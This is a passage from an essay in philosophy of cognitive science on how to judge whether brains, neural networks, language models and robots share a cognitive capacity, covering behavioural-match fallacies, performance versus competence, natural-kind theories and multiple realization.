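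Cao and Yamins argue that this prediction was hard to get right, because many alternatives did worse. These included untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that corresponded to other brain areas, and idealised models with perfect knowledge of the object's category. In terms of Bayes' rule, these comparisons are evidence that rivals would seldom match, but they cover only the rivals that someone had thought to build.

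The approach has since spread well beyond vision. Yamins and Nayebi list similar results for hearing, touch, movement, memory, language and decision-making, and report that networks which perform better on their tasks generally predict brain activity better. Standards have also become stricter. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 proposal by Feather and colleagues that a model should match a brain in both behaviour and internal representations as closely as different individuals match one another.

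Whittington and Dorrell think that a few biological constraints, such as limited energy and the fact that neurons can't fire at negative rates, may push brains and artificial networks towards similar algorithms. But they describe this thesis as far from substantiated. In vision, for example, they say researchers don't know the brain's algorithm and often don't even know the task. The success of vision networks is therefore better evidence that they represent some of the same information as the brain than that they process it by the same steps.

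### Guest and Martin's objection

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers in this field often commit a logical fallacy. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If a model does what people do, its results will correlate with data from people.
2. The model's results do correlate with data from people.
3. Therefore, the model does what people do.

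Concluding that two systems share a mechanism because their behaviour matches is affirming the consequent. A shared mechanism would produce matching behaviour, but the behaviour might match for some other reason. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and both show the right time. One runs on clockwork and the other is digital, so we would learn nothing about the inside of one by studying the inside of the other.

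They also accuse researchers of treating successes and failures differently. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If a match with human behaviour showed that a network works as people do, a mismatch like this should show that it doesn't. But researchers tend to conclude that the network needs different training or an extra component.

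Scientists who infer a shared mechanism from matching behaviour could reply that they are estimating probabilities, not offering a deductive proof. In *Affirming the explanandum*, Trpin (2024) points out that inferring a hypothesis from the evidence it explains has much the same structure as affirming the consequent, and uses Bayes' rule to work out when such an inference is justified. The premise "if the mechanism is shared, the systems will match" gives us the probability of a match under a shared mechanism. It is a fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from this alone, without asking how probable a match would be if the mechanisms were different.

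Bayes' rule supports Guest and Martin's conclusion about the clocks. Any working clock shows the right time, so two clocks showing the same time is no evidence that they share a mechanism. But if both stop just when the power fails, that is good evidence that both run on mains electricity, because a clockwork clock would very probably have kept going.

Guest and Martin anticipate the move to probability but don't think it is enough. They accept that cautious wording ("the model may work as people do") can avoid the fallacy, and that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form. But they insist that facts about the subject must support the inference. For example, we can generalise from the melting point of one sample of a chemical element to all others because an element is uniform, but we can't do this for wax because different waxes contain different substances.

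The reply answers the objection that the inference has a fallacious form, but researchers must still justify the probabilities. This is hard for brains because nobody has a list of all the mechanisms that could produce the data. With artificial networks, researchers can train many and count how often those with different mechanisms match in behaviour. In a small example from He and colleagues, 30 parity networks were all perfectly accurate despite their different internal structures, so accuracy on that task is no evidence about which structure a network has.

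### Different scores with the same competence

Likewise, a mismatch is strong evidence against a shared mechanism only if systems that share one would probably have matched. Suppose the initial probability of a shared mechanism is again 0.3, and systems without one fail to match 95 per cent of the time. If systems with a shared mechanism fail to match only 5 per cent of the time, a mismatch reduces the probability to 0.02. If the test is so awkward that even these systems fail to match half the time, a mismatch reduces it only to 0.18.

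Psychologists have long distinguished performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a nervous student may fail despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf draw on Firestone (2020), who applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines.

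Millière and Rathkopf argue that people readily use this distinction to explain away a language model's successes, but rarely to explain its failures. They call the resulting mistake auxiliary oversight: assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the competence, when something else may have caused the failure. (They separate this from mechanistic chauvinism, which dismisses a model's successes because its method differs from ours.)

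A model can fail a test because of the response format alone. Hu and Frank (2024) tested language models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. In one, they showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from tracking it.

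Unequal instructions can distort a comparison in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test items. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

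It can be hard to decide whether a task demand is separate from the competence under test. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on several kinds of analogy problem, including ones with strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse when the alphabet was reordered, and concluded that they lack a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. If that is right, help with counting should restore their performance. The help must not also solve the analogy, or a system with no competence in analogy would improve too.

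A system may also lack the time or memory to use what it has learned. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed with pen and paper. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses. In one test sentence, someone trying to put glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was "too big", and the model had to fill in what that was. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights were the same throughout, so the change in its answer didn't require a different learned mechanism.

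Two networks can share a mechanism but perform differently because one also contains another mechanism that interferes. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It developed a circuit that could solve the task in general while it still held memorised answers from training, which interfered on new problems until later training removed them. Before then, the network could score much lower than a fully trained one, although both contained the general circuit. The researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to find this out.

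## Cognitive kinds as recurring causal processes

To tell from their internals whether two systems have the same capacity, we need to know which similarities count. Psychologists who compare animals with people have long argued about this. When they ask whether rats have the capacity for empathy, they are asking why rats act as they do, as well as whether rats have a capability in the sense of reliable success. Two systems can therefore share a capability without sharing a capacity in this fuller sense.

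### Rat empathy and Move 37

*Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) describes disputes that persist even though both sides accept the same evidence. In one example, rats free a cagemate from a restraining cage, although they gain nothing material and are sometimes worse off for it. The researchers who reported this in 2011 concluded that the rats act to end distress, either their own or the trapped rat's, and called this motive arguably the rodent version of empathy. Sceptics want evidence that a rat acts only when the other is distressed, and that it would move away instead if that calmed the other. A defender can answer that people don't always pass this test. Someone may feel moved to hug an upset person even though the hug will upset them further, and most of us would still call that empathy.

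Boyle finds the same pattern in arguments about AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Commentators agreed that no human would have played its 37th move in the second game, which later proved crucial, and many people called it creative. AlphaGo chooses moves by building a tree of possible continuations and estimating their value, which resembles how people imagine scenarios when they solve problems. But it was trained only on standard Go, so it has no information about which moves would work in even a minor variant. A sceptic can insist that creativity requires a general understanding of the world, and an optimist can deny that it does.

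One way to test whether these disputes are only about words, as they appear to be, is to ban the contested word and see whether any disagreement remains. Boyle thinks that in many cases it would. Some psychologists would rather drop the question about empathy and ask which of its component mechanisms rats share with us. Boyle replies that researchers can't break a capacity into components until they have an account of what it is. They may also find it just as hard to agree on whether two species share a component.

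### Capacities as natural kinds

Boyle proposes that we read "do rats have empathy?" as "do rats have a capacity that belongs to the same natural kind as human empathy?". A natural kind is a category that reflects real structure in the world. "Natural" here means "not arbitrary", so artificial things can belong to natural kinds, as a diamond made in a laboratory does. The definition also allows a machine and an animal to belong to the same kind.

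She adopts the philosopher P. D. Magnus's view that a category is a natural kind for a scientific domain (a particular collection of objects and phenomena) if scientists need it to predict and explain what happens in that domain and no other category would work as well.

The devices that check permutations illustrate this standard. Knowing that a device sorts by repeatedly finding the smallest entry lets us predict how long it takes and how it will go wrong, which we can't do if we know only that it checks permutations correctly. An engineer who has to predict delays and faults therefore needs the category "sorter", but a user who only wants correct answers doesn't.

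### Polar bears and domain mismatch

Boyle's main example of a category that varies between domains is the polar bear. ABC island bears descend from both polar bears and brown bears, and can have fertile offspring with either. They are brown and share other adaptations with brown bears. A geneticist, who cares about which animals exchange genes, can count them as polar bears, but an ecologist, who cares about an animal's place in its ecosystem, won't. The two don't contradict each other, because each uses "polar bear" for the category that works in their own domain.

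The two categories share a name because both came from attempts to explain why the big white bears of the Arctic seem to belong together. Boyle calls a starting group like this an investigative kind. Researchers put its members together because they suspect a common basis and then look for it, and in this case they found two.

She argues that domain mismatch, in which people use one word according to the needs of different domains, occurs systematically when we compare minds. Our account of a capacity usually comes from the study of humans. In people, for example, mental simulation depends heavily on the hippocampus, a brain area that neither cuttlefish nor AlphaGo has. Anyone who asks whether cuttlefish or AlphaGo simulate already knows this, so they must have a broader category in mind. But it is hard to say in advance which nonhuman cases that category should include.

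The reason for asking whether two systems share a capability often helps decide which criterion to use. Researchers who study disorders of human empathy need a category based on similar biology. Those who study how empathy arose in our ancestors look for shared descent, and those who study why distant species evolve similar capacities look for similar evolutionary pressures. A rat might count as having empathy under some of these criteria and not others.

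Suppose a person and a household robot spend Tuesday in the same kitchen, and a week later they give identical, correct accounts of who came in, what broke and in what order. The robot produces its account by searching a log that its sensors recorded at the time. A neurologist who treats memory loss has no use for a category that includes both, but a scientist who studies how any agent can use particular past events to make plans might need one. Boyle's account implies that if we ask whether the robot "really" remembers without specifying a domain, it is at best indeterminate what we are asking.

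A comparison can also change our view of the human capacity. Psychologists looked for insight in animals. Insight here means suddenly solving a problem after being stuck. They found no special problem-solving mechanism, and began to doubt that people have one either. Perhaps several ordinary processes can each end in an "aha!" feeling. Boyle points out that one could then say that insight doesn't exist, that the word covers several different things, or that insight is the feeling.

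### Khalidi's simple causal theory

Boyle leaves open what holds the members of a kind together, but thinks it probably varies between sciences. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, says it is always causation. In *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), Khalidi applies this idea to the mind and calls it the simple causal theory.

He begins with projectibility. A category is projectible relative to a property if knowing that something belongs to the category justifies expecting it to have the property. From "this is an emerald" we can infer "this is green", but not "this is oval". Gold supports many such inferences, because any sample should melt at 1337 kelvin and have a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and a certain electrical conductivity. "Dirt" supports hardly any, because sand, oil and soot can all be dirt but have little in common except being unwanted where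 they are.

Khalidi's explanation is that some of gold's properties cause the others. Its core properties are its atomic number, 79, and any of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough to last. These cause derivative properties of the atom, such as its radius. When many of these atoms come together under suitable conditions, they cause further derivative properties, such as colour, density and melting point.

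He represents this as a network in which arrows lead from causes to effects:

- The core properties Q1, …, Qn, together with background conditions C, cause the derivative properties P1, …, Pm.
- These derivative properties, together with further conditions, cause other properties R1, …, Rk.

An arrow from one property to another means that intervening on the first can change the second while we hold everything else fixed. The arrows stand for types of process, so the same sequence should recur wherever the core properties occur under the right conditions. A kind is a node in this network with many arrows leading from it, directly or through other nodes. Kinds are projectible because the core properties tend to cause the derivative ones.

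We can sometimes infer in the other direction, from effects to causes. We can identify a metal as gold from its colour, shine and softness, but only if we describe them precisely enough to exclude pyrite, which looks similar but has a different composition. Inferring a shared capacity from matching answers carries the same risk, because the box-ticker and the sorter can give the same answers through different processes.

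Khalidi accepts that kinds can have fuzzy boundaries and that some categories are more natural than others. Categories differ in naturalness partly because some causal links are easier to interfere with than others. Little will stop pure gold from melting at its usual temperature, but many changes in an ecosystem could stop a tiger from hunting. Some kinds also have many more effects than others. Gold has more derivative properties than the electron, although the electron's properties occur together more strictly.

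Shared properties aren't enough to make a natural kind. Khalidi imagines a billionaire whose factory makes identical widgets that serve no purpose. Each has a mass of one kilogram and a length of ten centimetres, but these properties don't cause each other, and together they don't regularly cause anything else. "Widget" is therefore a poor candidate for a natural kind. "Senior citizen" has the same weakness if it means only a citizen who has reached an age specified by law. "Refugee" is a better candidate, because fleeing persecution has regular causes and consequences.

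On this theory, two systems have the same capacity if they share its core properties, and these give rise to the same further properties through the same type of causal process. The core properties don't have to be physical parts, since Khalidi allows functional as well as structural kinds, with or without a mechanism. A person and a machine built quite differently could therefore share a functional kind, as long as the function leads to similar further effects in both, but giving the same final answers would not be enough.

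### Episodic memory and causal history

Past causes can also matter, as in Khalidi's argument that episodic memory is a kind. Episodic memory is memory of particular experiences, such as one's tenth birthday, rather than general knowledge about birthdays. Ward's *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds* summarises Khalidi's view that people have a dedicated system for episodic memory, which evolved to preserve information about past events so that people can register exceptions to their general knowledge. Khalidi also argues that the distinctive feeling of remembering may have evolved alongside the ability to keep this information.

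He classifies the capacity partly by its evolutionary history, and each memory by its history within the person's life. A memory is episodic because this capacity produced it, and it is a memory of, for example, a tenth birthday because it carries a trace of that day.

Scientists in other fields often classify things by their past. Geologists, for example, call a rock sedimentary because of how it formed. In Khalidi's network, the arrows converge on such a kind rather than leading away from it. These kinds are still projectible, because we can infer past events from what we find now. Members of most such kinds also share present properties, as sedimentary rocks do.

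The kitchen robot meets part of this standard. Tuesday's events caused the entries in its log, and the entries cause its answers. A second robot that was never in the kitchen might give the same answers because its owner typed in an account of Tuesday. Its entries would not be traces of anything it had recorded, so they would fail a condition that the first robot's entries meet.

It is less clear whether the first robot has the capacity, because its log came from designers rather than evolution. Khalidi thinks that artefacts with functions can form natural kinds, but he also describes the cognitive domain as concerned with the behaviour of "creatures who have evolved to flexibly process information", which robots are not. The robot might qualify if someone widened his account to include any system that has acquired the function of preserving traces of past events, whether through evolution,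 design or training.

### Boyd's clusters and shared mechanisms

Khalidi's theory is a looser version of Richard Boyd's older one, which held that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that regularly occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. In Boyle's example, the itchy rash, fever, aches and loss of appetite of chickenpox tend to occur together because one virus causes them all. Patients can differ in their exact symptoms and still have the same disease.

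Khalidi still defines kinds by clusters of properties and their causes, but drops the requirement that a mechanism maintain the clusters. Gold, for example, is a kind even though no feedback process restores its properties when one changes. Boyd intended his model to cover at most the kinds found in sciences such as biology, geology and psychology, so the example of gold matters less for cognition.

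On Boyd's account, two systems have the same capacity if they share enough of the cluster's properties and the same sort of mechanism holds those properties together in both. The robot probably doesn't have the same capacity as a person, because a person's memory of Tuesday fades, comes with a feeling of reliving the day and may absorb details that someone else suggested later, while the log need not do any of this. A machine that imitated all of these properties would still need a similar mechanism behind them. Boyle thinks researchers often assess machines in roughly this way. For example, some doubt that machine vision systems really see, because images that fool them seem to reveal a mechanism very different from ours.

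Under a simpler rule that ignores the cluster, two capacities are the same if the same kind of mechanism produces them. Whether the robot has the same capacity as a person then depends on how we describe the mechanism. If we mention neurons and the hippocampus, no current robot has human memory. If we say only that a system stores a record of an event and later retrieves it from a cue, the person and the robot have the same capacity. Deciding how much detail to include is a separate problem.

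Classifying by mechanism alone can also imply that a familiar capacity is not a kind. Many researchers now think that a single simulation system in the brain underlies both remembering and imagining. *Eliminating episodic memory* (Andonovski et al., 2024) observes that episodic memory would then seem to have no dedicated system, which casts doubt on whether it is a kind. The paper argues against that conclusion by citing recent evidence of mechanisms and representations specific to memory. Khalidi's theory may be less vulnerable to this problem, because the function of preserving traces of past events could distinguish remembering from imagining even if the two shared most of their mechanisms.

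### Cognitive homology

Biologists usually classify body parts by homology, meaning shared ancestry, rather than by function. A human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing are homologous because all three evolved from the forelimb of a common ancestor. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin look alike and are both used for swimming, but they have different structures and evolved separately, so biologists call them analogous.

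Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, want to classify cognitive capacities by homology. Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, similarly wants a psychology that treats types of cognitive ability as evolved traits. This is difficult because homology concerns structure, while we usually describe a capacity by its function.

Krickel and Goddu reject two earlier solutions. Claudia García compares the positions that two cognitive systems occupy within larger systems that have the same function. But to show that the larger systems have the same function, we would have to compare their positions in still larger ones, and so on. Vincent Bergeron starts from homologous brain structures and asks what each contributes to cognition. Krickel and Goddu object that a description broad enough to cover everything a structure does is too vague to be useful.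 For example, a description of the amygdala as directing the brain's resources to whatever is relevant would also fit the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and several other areas.

Their own solution is based on how a capacity develops. It borrows an idea that James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner proposed for bodily traits, the character identity mechanism ("character" is a biologist's word for a trait). Such a mechanism determines which trait an organism grows, while other mechanisms determine details such as size and colour. In insects, one such mechanism involves the gene Ultrabithorax. When researchers switch the gene off, a forewing grows in place of the hindwing.

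Krickel and Goddu compare such a mechanism to the knot in a bow tie. Various earlier processes feed into it, it produces one trait, and later processes modify that trait in different ways. The organism has no other way to develop the trait, so evolution tends to preserve the mechanism. This explains how a trait can keep its identity while its appearance changes.

Two species have the same cognitive capacity if and only if the same character identity mechanism produces it in both. For cognition, that mechanism would have to include learning and the environment as well as the brain. Krickel and Goddu apply this to human syntax and birdsong. Babies need to hear speech and practise by babbling, and young songbirds likewise need to hear adult song and practise by producing immature song. Some neurons crucial to song learning also resemble cell types in the mammalian cortex. But human syntax can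 produce an unlimited number of sentences, while birdsong is far more restricted. Krickel and Goddu leave open whether the two are the same capacity until researchers have found the necessary parts of both developmental mechanisms and compared them.

Their proposal concerns species, but the same rule applied to machines would give matching behaviour very little weight. The kitchen robot's memory would be at best analogous to a person's, as a shark's fin is to a dolphin's flipper. Even a machine that ran the same algorithm as a person would not satisfy the rule if it had acquired the algorithm by a different developmental route. The rule is useful for studying how capacities evolved, but predicting whether an intervention will affect two existing systems in the same way requires knowledge of their present causal structure. For two artificial systems, the nearest thing to shared development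 might be a similar learning history, which Boyle suggests could be a reason to think they use the same kind of representation.

### Which causal nodes count as kinds

Almost anything is a node in some causal network. In a review of Khalidi's *Cognitive Ontology*, Figdor (2023) objects that Khalidi gives no principled rule for deciding which of these nodes are kinds.

Figdor thinks that Khalidi admits some doubtful kinds as a result, such as innateness. Khalidi draws a network of the properties of innate traits, in which their ability to develop from very little information causes them not to be learned. Figdor replies that both properties describe the same end of a scale from poor to rich input, so one can't cause the other, just as being cold doesn't cause a room not to be hot. She also suspects that the properties seem to cluster only to people who already believe that much of the mind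 is innate.

Khalidi's own definition of a causal arrow could handle the example. Under that definition, there is no arrow between two properties if no intervention can change one while leaving the other free to respond. Figdor's criticism of innateness would then show that Khalidi misapplied the theory, without refuting it.

The missing rule is a harder problem. Khalidi says kinds are highly connected nodes, which excludes the widgets and lets us rank the other candidates, but he sets no minimum number of connections. John Stuart Mill thought a real kind must have an inexhaustible number of properties, while Charles Peirce seemed to require only one beyond those that define it. Khalidi rejects Mill's requirement and leaves open whether one is enough.

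Boyle's standard could fill the gap. Under it, a node counts as a kind for a domain if no other category would support predictions and explanations in that domain equally well. Khalidi could accept this with little change to his view, since he already holds that different sciences classify the same things in crosscutting ways. But identifying the kinds in a causal diagram would then also require knowing what the diagram is meant to help predict.

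### Inside the head

Khalidi also claims that cognitive scientists often classify by history and environment, while neuroscientists usually classify by what is inside the head. Ward objects that a system can have an evolved function that doesn't determine what kind of system it is. Some neural systems have evolved functions too, and Khalidi thinks neuroscientists classify them by their internal features.

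She also distinguishes evidence that something belongs to a kind from what makes it belong. A rumbling stomach is a sign of hunger but doesn't make anyone hungry. A memory's causal history might likewise be only a sign that it is a memory. False memories seem to support her, since they are episodic memories without the usual link to a past event.

In reply to Ward, Khalidi agrees that an evolved function doesn't force us to classify by history. For some purposes we group the wings of birds and aeroplanes together, and for others, such as studying how birds' wings evolved, we separate them. But he maintains that cognitive scientists often classify by history because they want to understand what a capacity evolved to do. False memories still count as episodic memories, he says, because the capacity for episodic memory produced them.

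Ward answers that this makes classification by history much less distinctive. If a state can count as historical because of where in the head it came from, so can a pattern of neural firing that started in a particular brain region. Figdor similarly notes that human brains are primate brains, so descent already matters to how we classify them. *Who's In and Who's Out of the Cognitive Kinding Game?* also challenges Khalidi's appeal to practice, arguing that his norms for classifying cognition shape his picture of what cognitive scientists do, not the other way round. If so, the practice can't independently support the norms.

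These objections weaken the contrast between cognitive and neural kinds more than they weaken the causal theory, which allows both kinds to depend on history. The objections still matter when we compare two particular systems. Suppose the two kitchen robots have the same hardware and software, and the account the owner typed into the second matches the first robot's log character for character. No test of their answers or experiment on their circuits would now tell them apart. We should put them in one category when predicting what they will do next. But we need to separate them to find out what happened on Tuesday, because only the first robot's log is a record of events in the kitchen, while the second's is only as reliable as its owner.

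## How different two mechanisms may be and still count as one kind

Any two mechanisms differ in some detail, if only in the arrangement of their atoms, and match under some vague enough description. The rule "same kind of mechanism, same capacity" therefore cannot be applied until someone decides which differences to ignore.

*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) breaks the decision about whether two mechanisms count as one kind into three connected problems. The paper is about neuroscience, where many researchers hope to learn which mental capacities people have by finding the brain mechanisms that produce them.

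### Which tasks elicit which capacity

Researchers cannot observe a capacity directly, so they infer it from how people perform on a task. They then need a reason to think the task measures this capacity and not another. Francken and colleagues call this the operationalization problem.

One example is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action one is about to perform. In the stop-signal task, a person is told to press a key when a face appears, unless a stop signal comes before the press. On the usual account, the face starts a process that ends in a key press, and the signal starts a second process that cancels the first. If the signal comes late, the first process often finishes before the second, and the person presses the key by mistake. Researchers use these errors to estimate how long a person needs to stop, and count a shorter time as better inhibition.

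The Simon task, like the stop-signal task, is supposed to measure inhibition. A person may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. This takes longer than when both are on the same side, supposedly because the person starts to respond on the right and has to interrupt the movement. But one could also describe the task as choosing between two responses. If people who do well on one task also do well on the other, this confirms that the tasks measure inhibition only if we already assume that both do. Psychologists have also adapted the stop-signal task for sheep, and a sheep that stops in time may use a different mechanism than a person does.

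One way to judge whether two tasks draw on the same capacity is to check whether they engage the same mechanism, and neuroscientists do reason this way. For example, memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood experience are both standard tests of remembering, but McDermott and colleagues found in 2009 that they activate partly different brain regions. That could be a reason to think they draw on different capacities.

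### How much detail to include

The remedy works only if we can tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which raises what Francken and colleagues call the abstraction problem. They illustrate it with magnets, an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A lodestone is a natural rock, possibly magnetised by lightning. A ceramic magnet is made by heating powder and pressing it in a magnetic field, and an electromagnet is a coil of wire carrying a current. All three attract iron, so they count as one kind if we classify them by behaviour, but not if we classify them by how their magnetism arises.

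Classifying systems by behaviour can group things that most people would want to keep apart. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was tracking small movements of the questioner's head. His method has so little in common with calculation that almost any description of the two mechanisms would separate him from a person trained in arithmetic.

If every difference mattered, no two mechanisms would be of the same kind, and nothing we learned about one would apply to another. No two brains, for example, match cell for cell, and even one person's brain changes from moment to moment.

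Many cases lie between these extremes. For example, the brain uses expectations to pick out a picture from visual noise. It might do this by suppressing expected signals and passing on only the surprising ones, or by strengthening expected signals so that they outweigh competing ones. Both mechanisms use prediction to help perception, but they have opposite effects on the expected signal. Francken and colleagues conclude that a difference matters if it bears on what we want to explain, predict or control.

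### Where a mechanism ends

We also have to decide which parts belong to a mechanism and which are background conditions. An electromagnet attracts nothing without a power supply, but it isn't obvious that the power supply is part of the magnet. Its strength also changes with the surrounding temperature, which seems even odder to count as a part.

This boundary problem can change whether two mechanisms count as the same. The repeat-finder from the permutation task wrongly accepts [1,2,7] because it doesn't check whether an entry is too large. Suppose an engineer puts a filter in front of it that rejects any list with an entry outside the range 1 to n. The combined device correctly classifies every list of n whole numbers. The mechanism is new if the filter counts as one of its parts, but the same as before if the filter counts as a background condition.

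In practice, neuroscientists decide which parts of the brain are relevant by comparing brain activity during a task with activity at rest, or by comparing the task performance of people with and without damage to an area. Either way, the result depends on which task they chose.

### The cycle of kinds

The problems therefore form a circle. We compare the mechanisms behind two tasks to find out whether the tasks measure the same capacity. Comparing mechanisms requires choosing a level of detail and a boundary, and those choices depend on which capacity we are trying to explain. But we know about capacities only through tasks. Francken and colleagues call this the cycle of kinds.

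They argue that it isn't a vicious circle, because the tasks we come back to needn't be the ones we started with. In research on visual expectation, one experiment with lines and shapes suggested that the brain suppresses expected signals, while a study of illusory contours suggested that it strengthens them. Kok and colleagues (2012) then used a different task, in which sounds told people what pattern to expect. Their results favoured strengthening, at least for now. Early research on temperature developed in a similar way. Scientists started from the feeling of hotness, without knowing what, if anything, it detected, and gradually corrected their concepts and measurements against each other.

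The process can stop when tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together without forcing. This is a reasonable account of how scientists make progress, but the process doesn't guarantee a single result. Francken and colleagues admit that a stable scheme may be only the best of those close to where the scientists began, and that a very different one might do better. They also leave open whether a science may have more than one.

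### The argument for multiple realization

Philosophers of mind have debated since the 1960s whether one capacity can have mechanisms of relevantly different kinds in different systems. The thesis that it can is called multiple realization, and the mechanisms (or physical states) are called the capacity's realizers.

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. The theory requires every creature that can feel pain, including reptiles and octopuses, to be capable of that same state. Putnam granted that this was possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory was meant to cover every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, occurred in both mammals and octopuses but had a different physical and chemical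 basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state.

Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Such a state is defined by how it leads, given sensory input, to other states and to behaviour, whatever the organism is made of. He also wrote that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and "a much weaker reason" to suspect similar physical details. This applies directly to comparing systems from the outside.

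Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument from pain to the sciences in general. Gresham's law in economics is, roughly, that bad money drives out good. People have paid with dollar bills, signed cheques and strings of wampum (shell beads). A physical description that covered every payment would be a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", and that list would not appear in any law of physics. Yet the economic law, if true, holds for all payments, whatever they are made of. Fodor thought psychology was probably like this, particularly if machines can have psychological states.

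Defenders of the brain-state theory can reply that an identity may hold within a limited domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces this reply to David Lewis and illustrates it with temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion. It must be something else in a vacuum, which has a temperature but no molecules. Physicists nevertheless say what temperature is in each case. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses.

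The permutation procedures don't fit this argument perfectly. The sorter and the box-ticker have different functional organisations if we describe them step by step, because they pass through different states, but the same one if we describe them only as devices that take in a list and give a yes or no. Putnam accepted that one system can satisfy many such descriptions, so calling a capacity functional doesn't tell us which description to use. He later argued that even systems in different computational states can share a mental state. If he was right, two systems could share a capacity even if their algorithms differ.

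Fodor's argument also depends on there being an informative generalization that holds for all the realizers. Every correct permutation checker rejects any ten-entry list that doesn't add up to 55, but this follows from its answers being correct. Gresham's law, by contrast, can't be derived from the definition of money. "Permutation checker" and "money" both have many realizers, but "permutation checker" supports far fewer predictions.

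### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, argue that philosophers accepted multiple realization too easily because they never worked out which differences count. They propose that things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another system of classification puts them in different kinds.
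3. What makes them different in the second system is among the things that make them the same in the first.
4. The difference between As and Bs is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Two corkscrews with different coloured handles fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length fail the fourth, because although the difference affects how they work, we expect such variation among corkscrews of one type. Levin (2016) explains in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book* that a corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two do count as multiple realizers, since each removes corks using the parts that distinguish it from the other.

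The two systems must also have enough in common. In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), Polger and Shapiro count digital and analogue watches as different realizations of a watch, but exclude the hourglass because it isn't enough like a watch.

The sorter and the box-ticker pass this test. Both are permutation checkers, but a classification by algorithm puts them in different kinds. The steps that distinguish them are also the steps that produce their answers. And sorting differs from ticking boxes by more than one box-ticker differs from another that checks its boxes in reverse order. Two copies of the sorter, one using red index cards and the other blue, would fail the third condition, as the corkscrews with coloured handles do.

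Polger and Shapiro accept that some capacities may have several realizers, but they think many of the standard examples fail to show this. In one example, scientists rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. According to Levin, Polger and Shapiro reply that the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones at telling some things apart, and that their sight resembled normal sight only to the extent that cells in the hearing area had rearranged themselves like cells in the visual area. The mechanism was therefore largely the same where the capacity was the same.

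Even if the mechanisms differ, a defender of the brain-state theory can still deny that there is one capacity. Sea slugs, mice and people all have memory, but Polger and Shapiro argue that "memory" covers several related capacities, each of which only some of these animals have. Splitting a capacity in this way is often good science, but a theorist who does so whenever the mechanisms differ will never find a case of multiple realization. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, argues that finding two realizers does not always justify concluding that there are two kinds. To justify splitting memory, Polger and Shapiro point to psychological differences that scientists already recognise among its kinds. If the capability is just giving the right answers, there is no such independent evidence for separating the sorter's capability from the box-ticker's.

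### Mechanistic chauvinism

Defining a capacity by how humans exercise it can exclude systems that have the capacity but exercise it differently. Baysan introduces the dispute in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book* by asking whether fish can swim, which is doubtful if swimming is exactly what people do when they swim. People make the same mistake about language models when they deny that a model has real competence, however well it performs, because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf describe this as mechanistic chauvinism.

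Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that learns a general procedure for addition can add, even if no human uses that procedure, and that it might add better than we can. The criterion is whether the procedure is general and flexible. People also add in different ways. Some count up from one of the numbers and others work column by column, yet we accept that both groups can add.

One objection is that human thought is the right standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start there, but they treat a human capacity as what Boyle calls an investigative kind, a starting point for research that may change the category. They also object to definitions that mention hardware. If a competence requires neurons by definition, a silicon machine can't have it,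 and no experiment could be relevant. They therefore recommend comparing systems at the level of the algorithm.

We can still dismiss a success because of how the system achieved it. Hans's method fails if the questioner is hidden from him or doesn't know the answer, and a table of memorised sums fails on any sum that isn't in the table. Millière and Rathkopf deny for this reason that a model with such a table is competent at addition. Their test is less clear for a complete table, such as the one for lists of three numbers, because it already covers every case. To exclude it, we would have to ask what the device could do with longer lists.

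### Standards that are too loose

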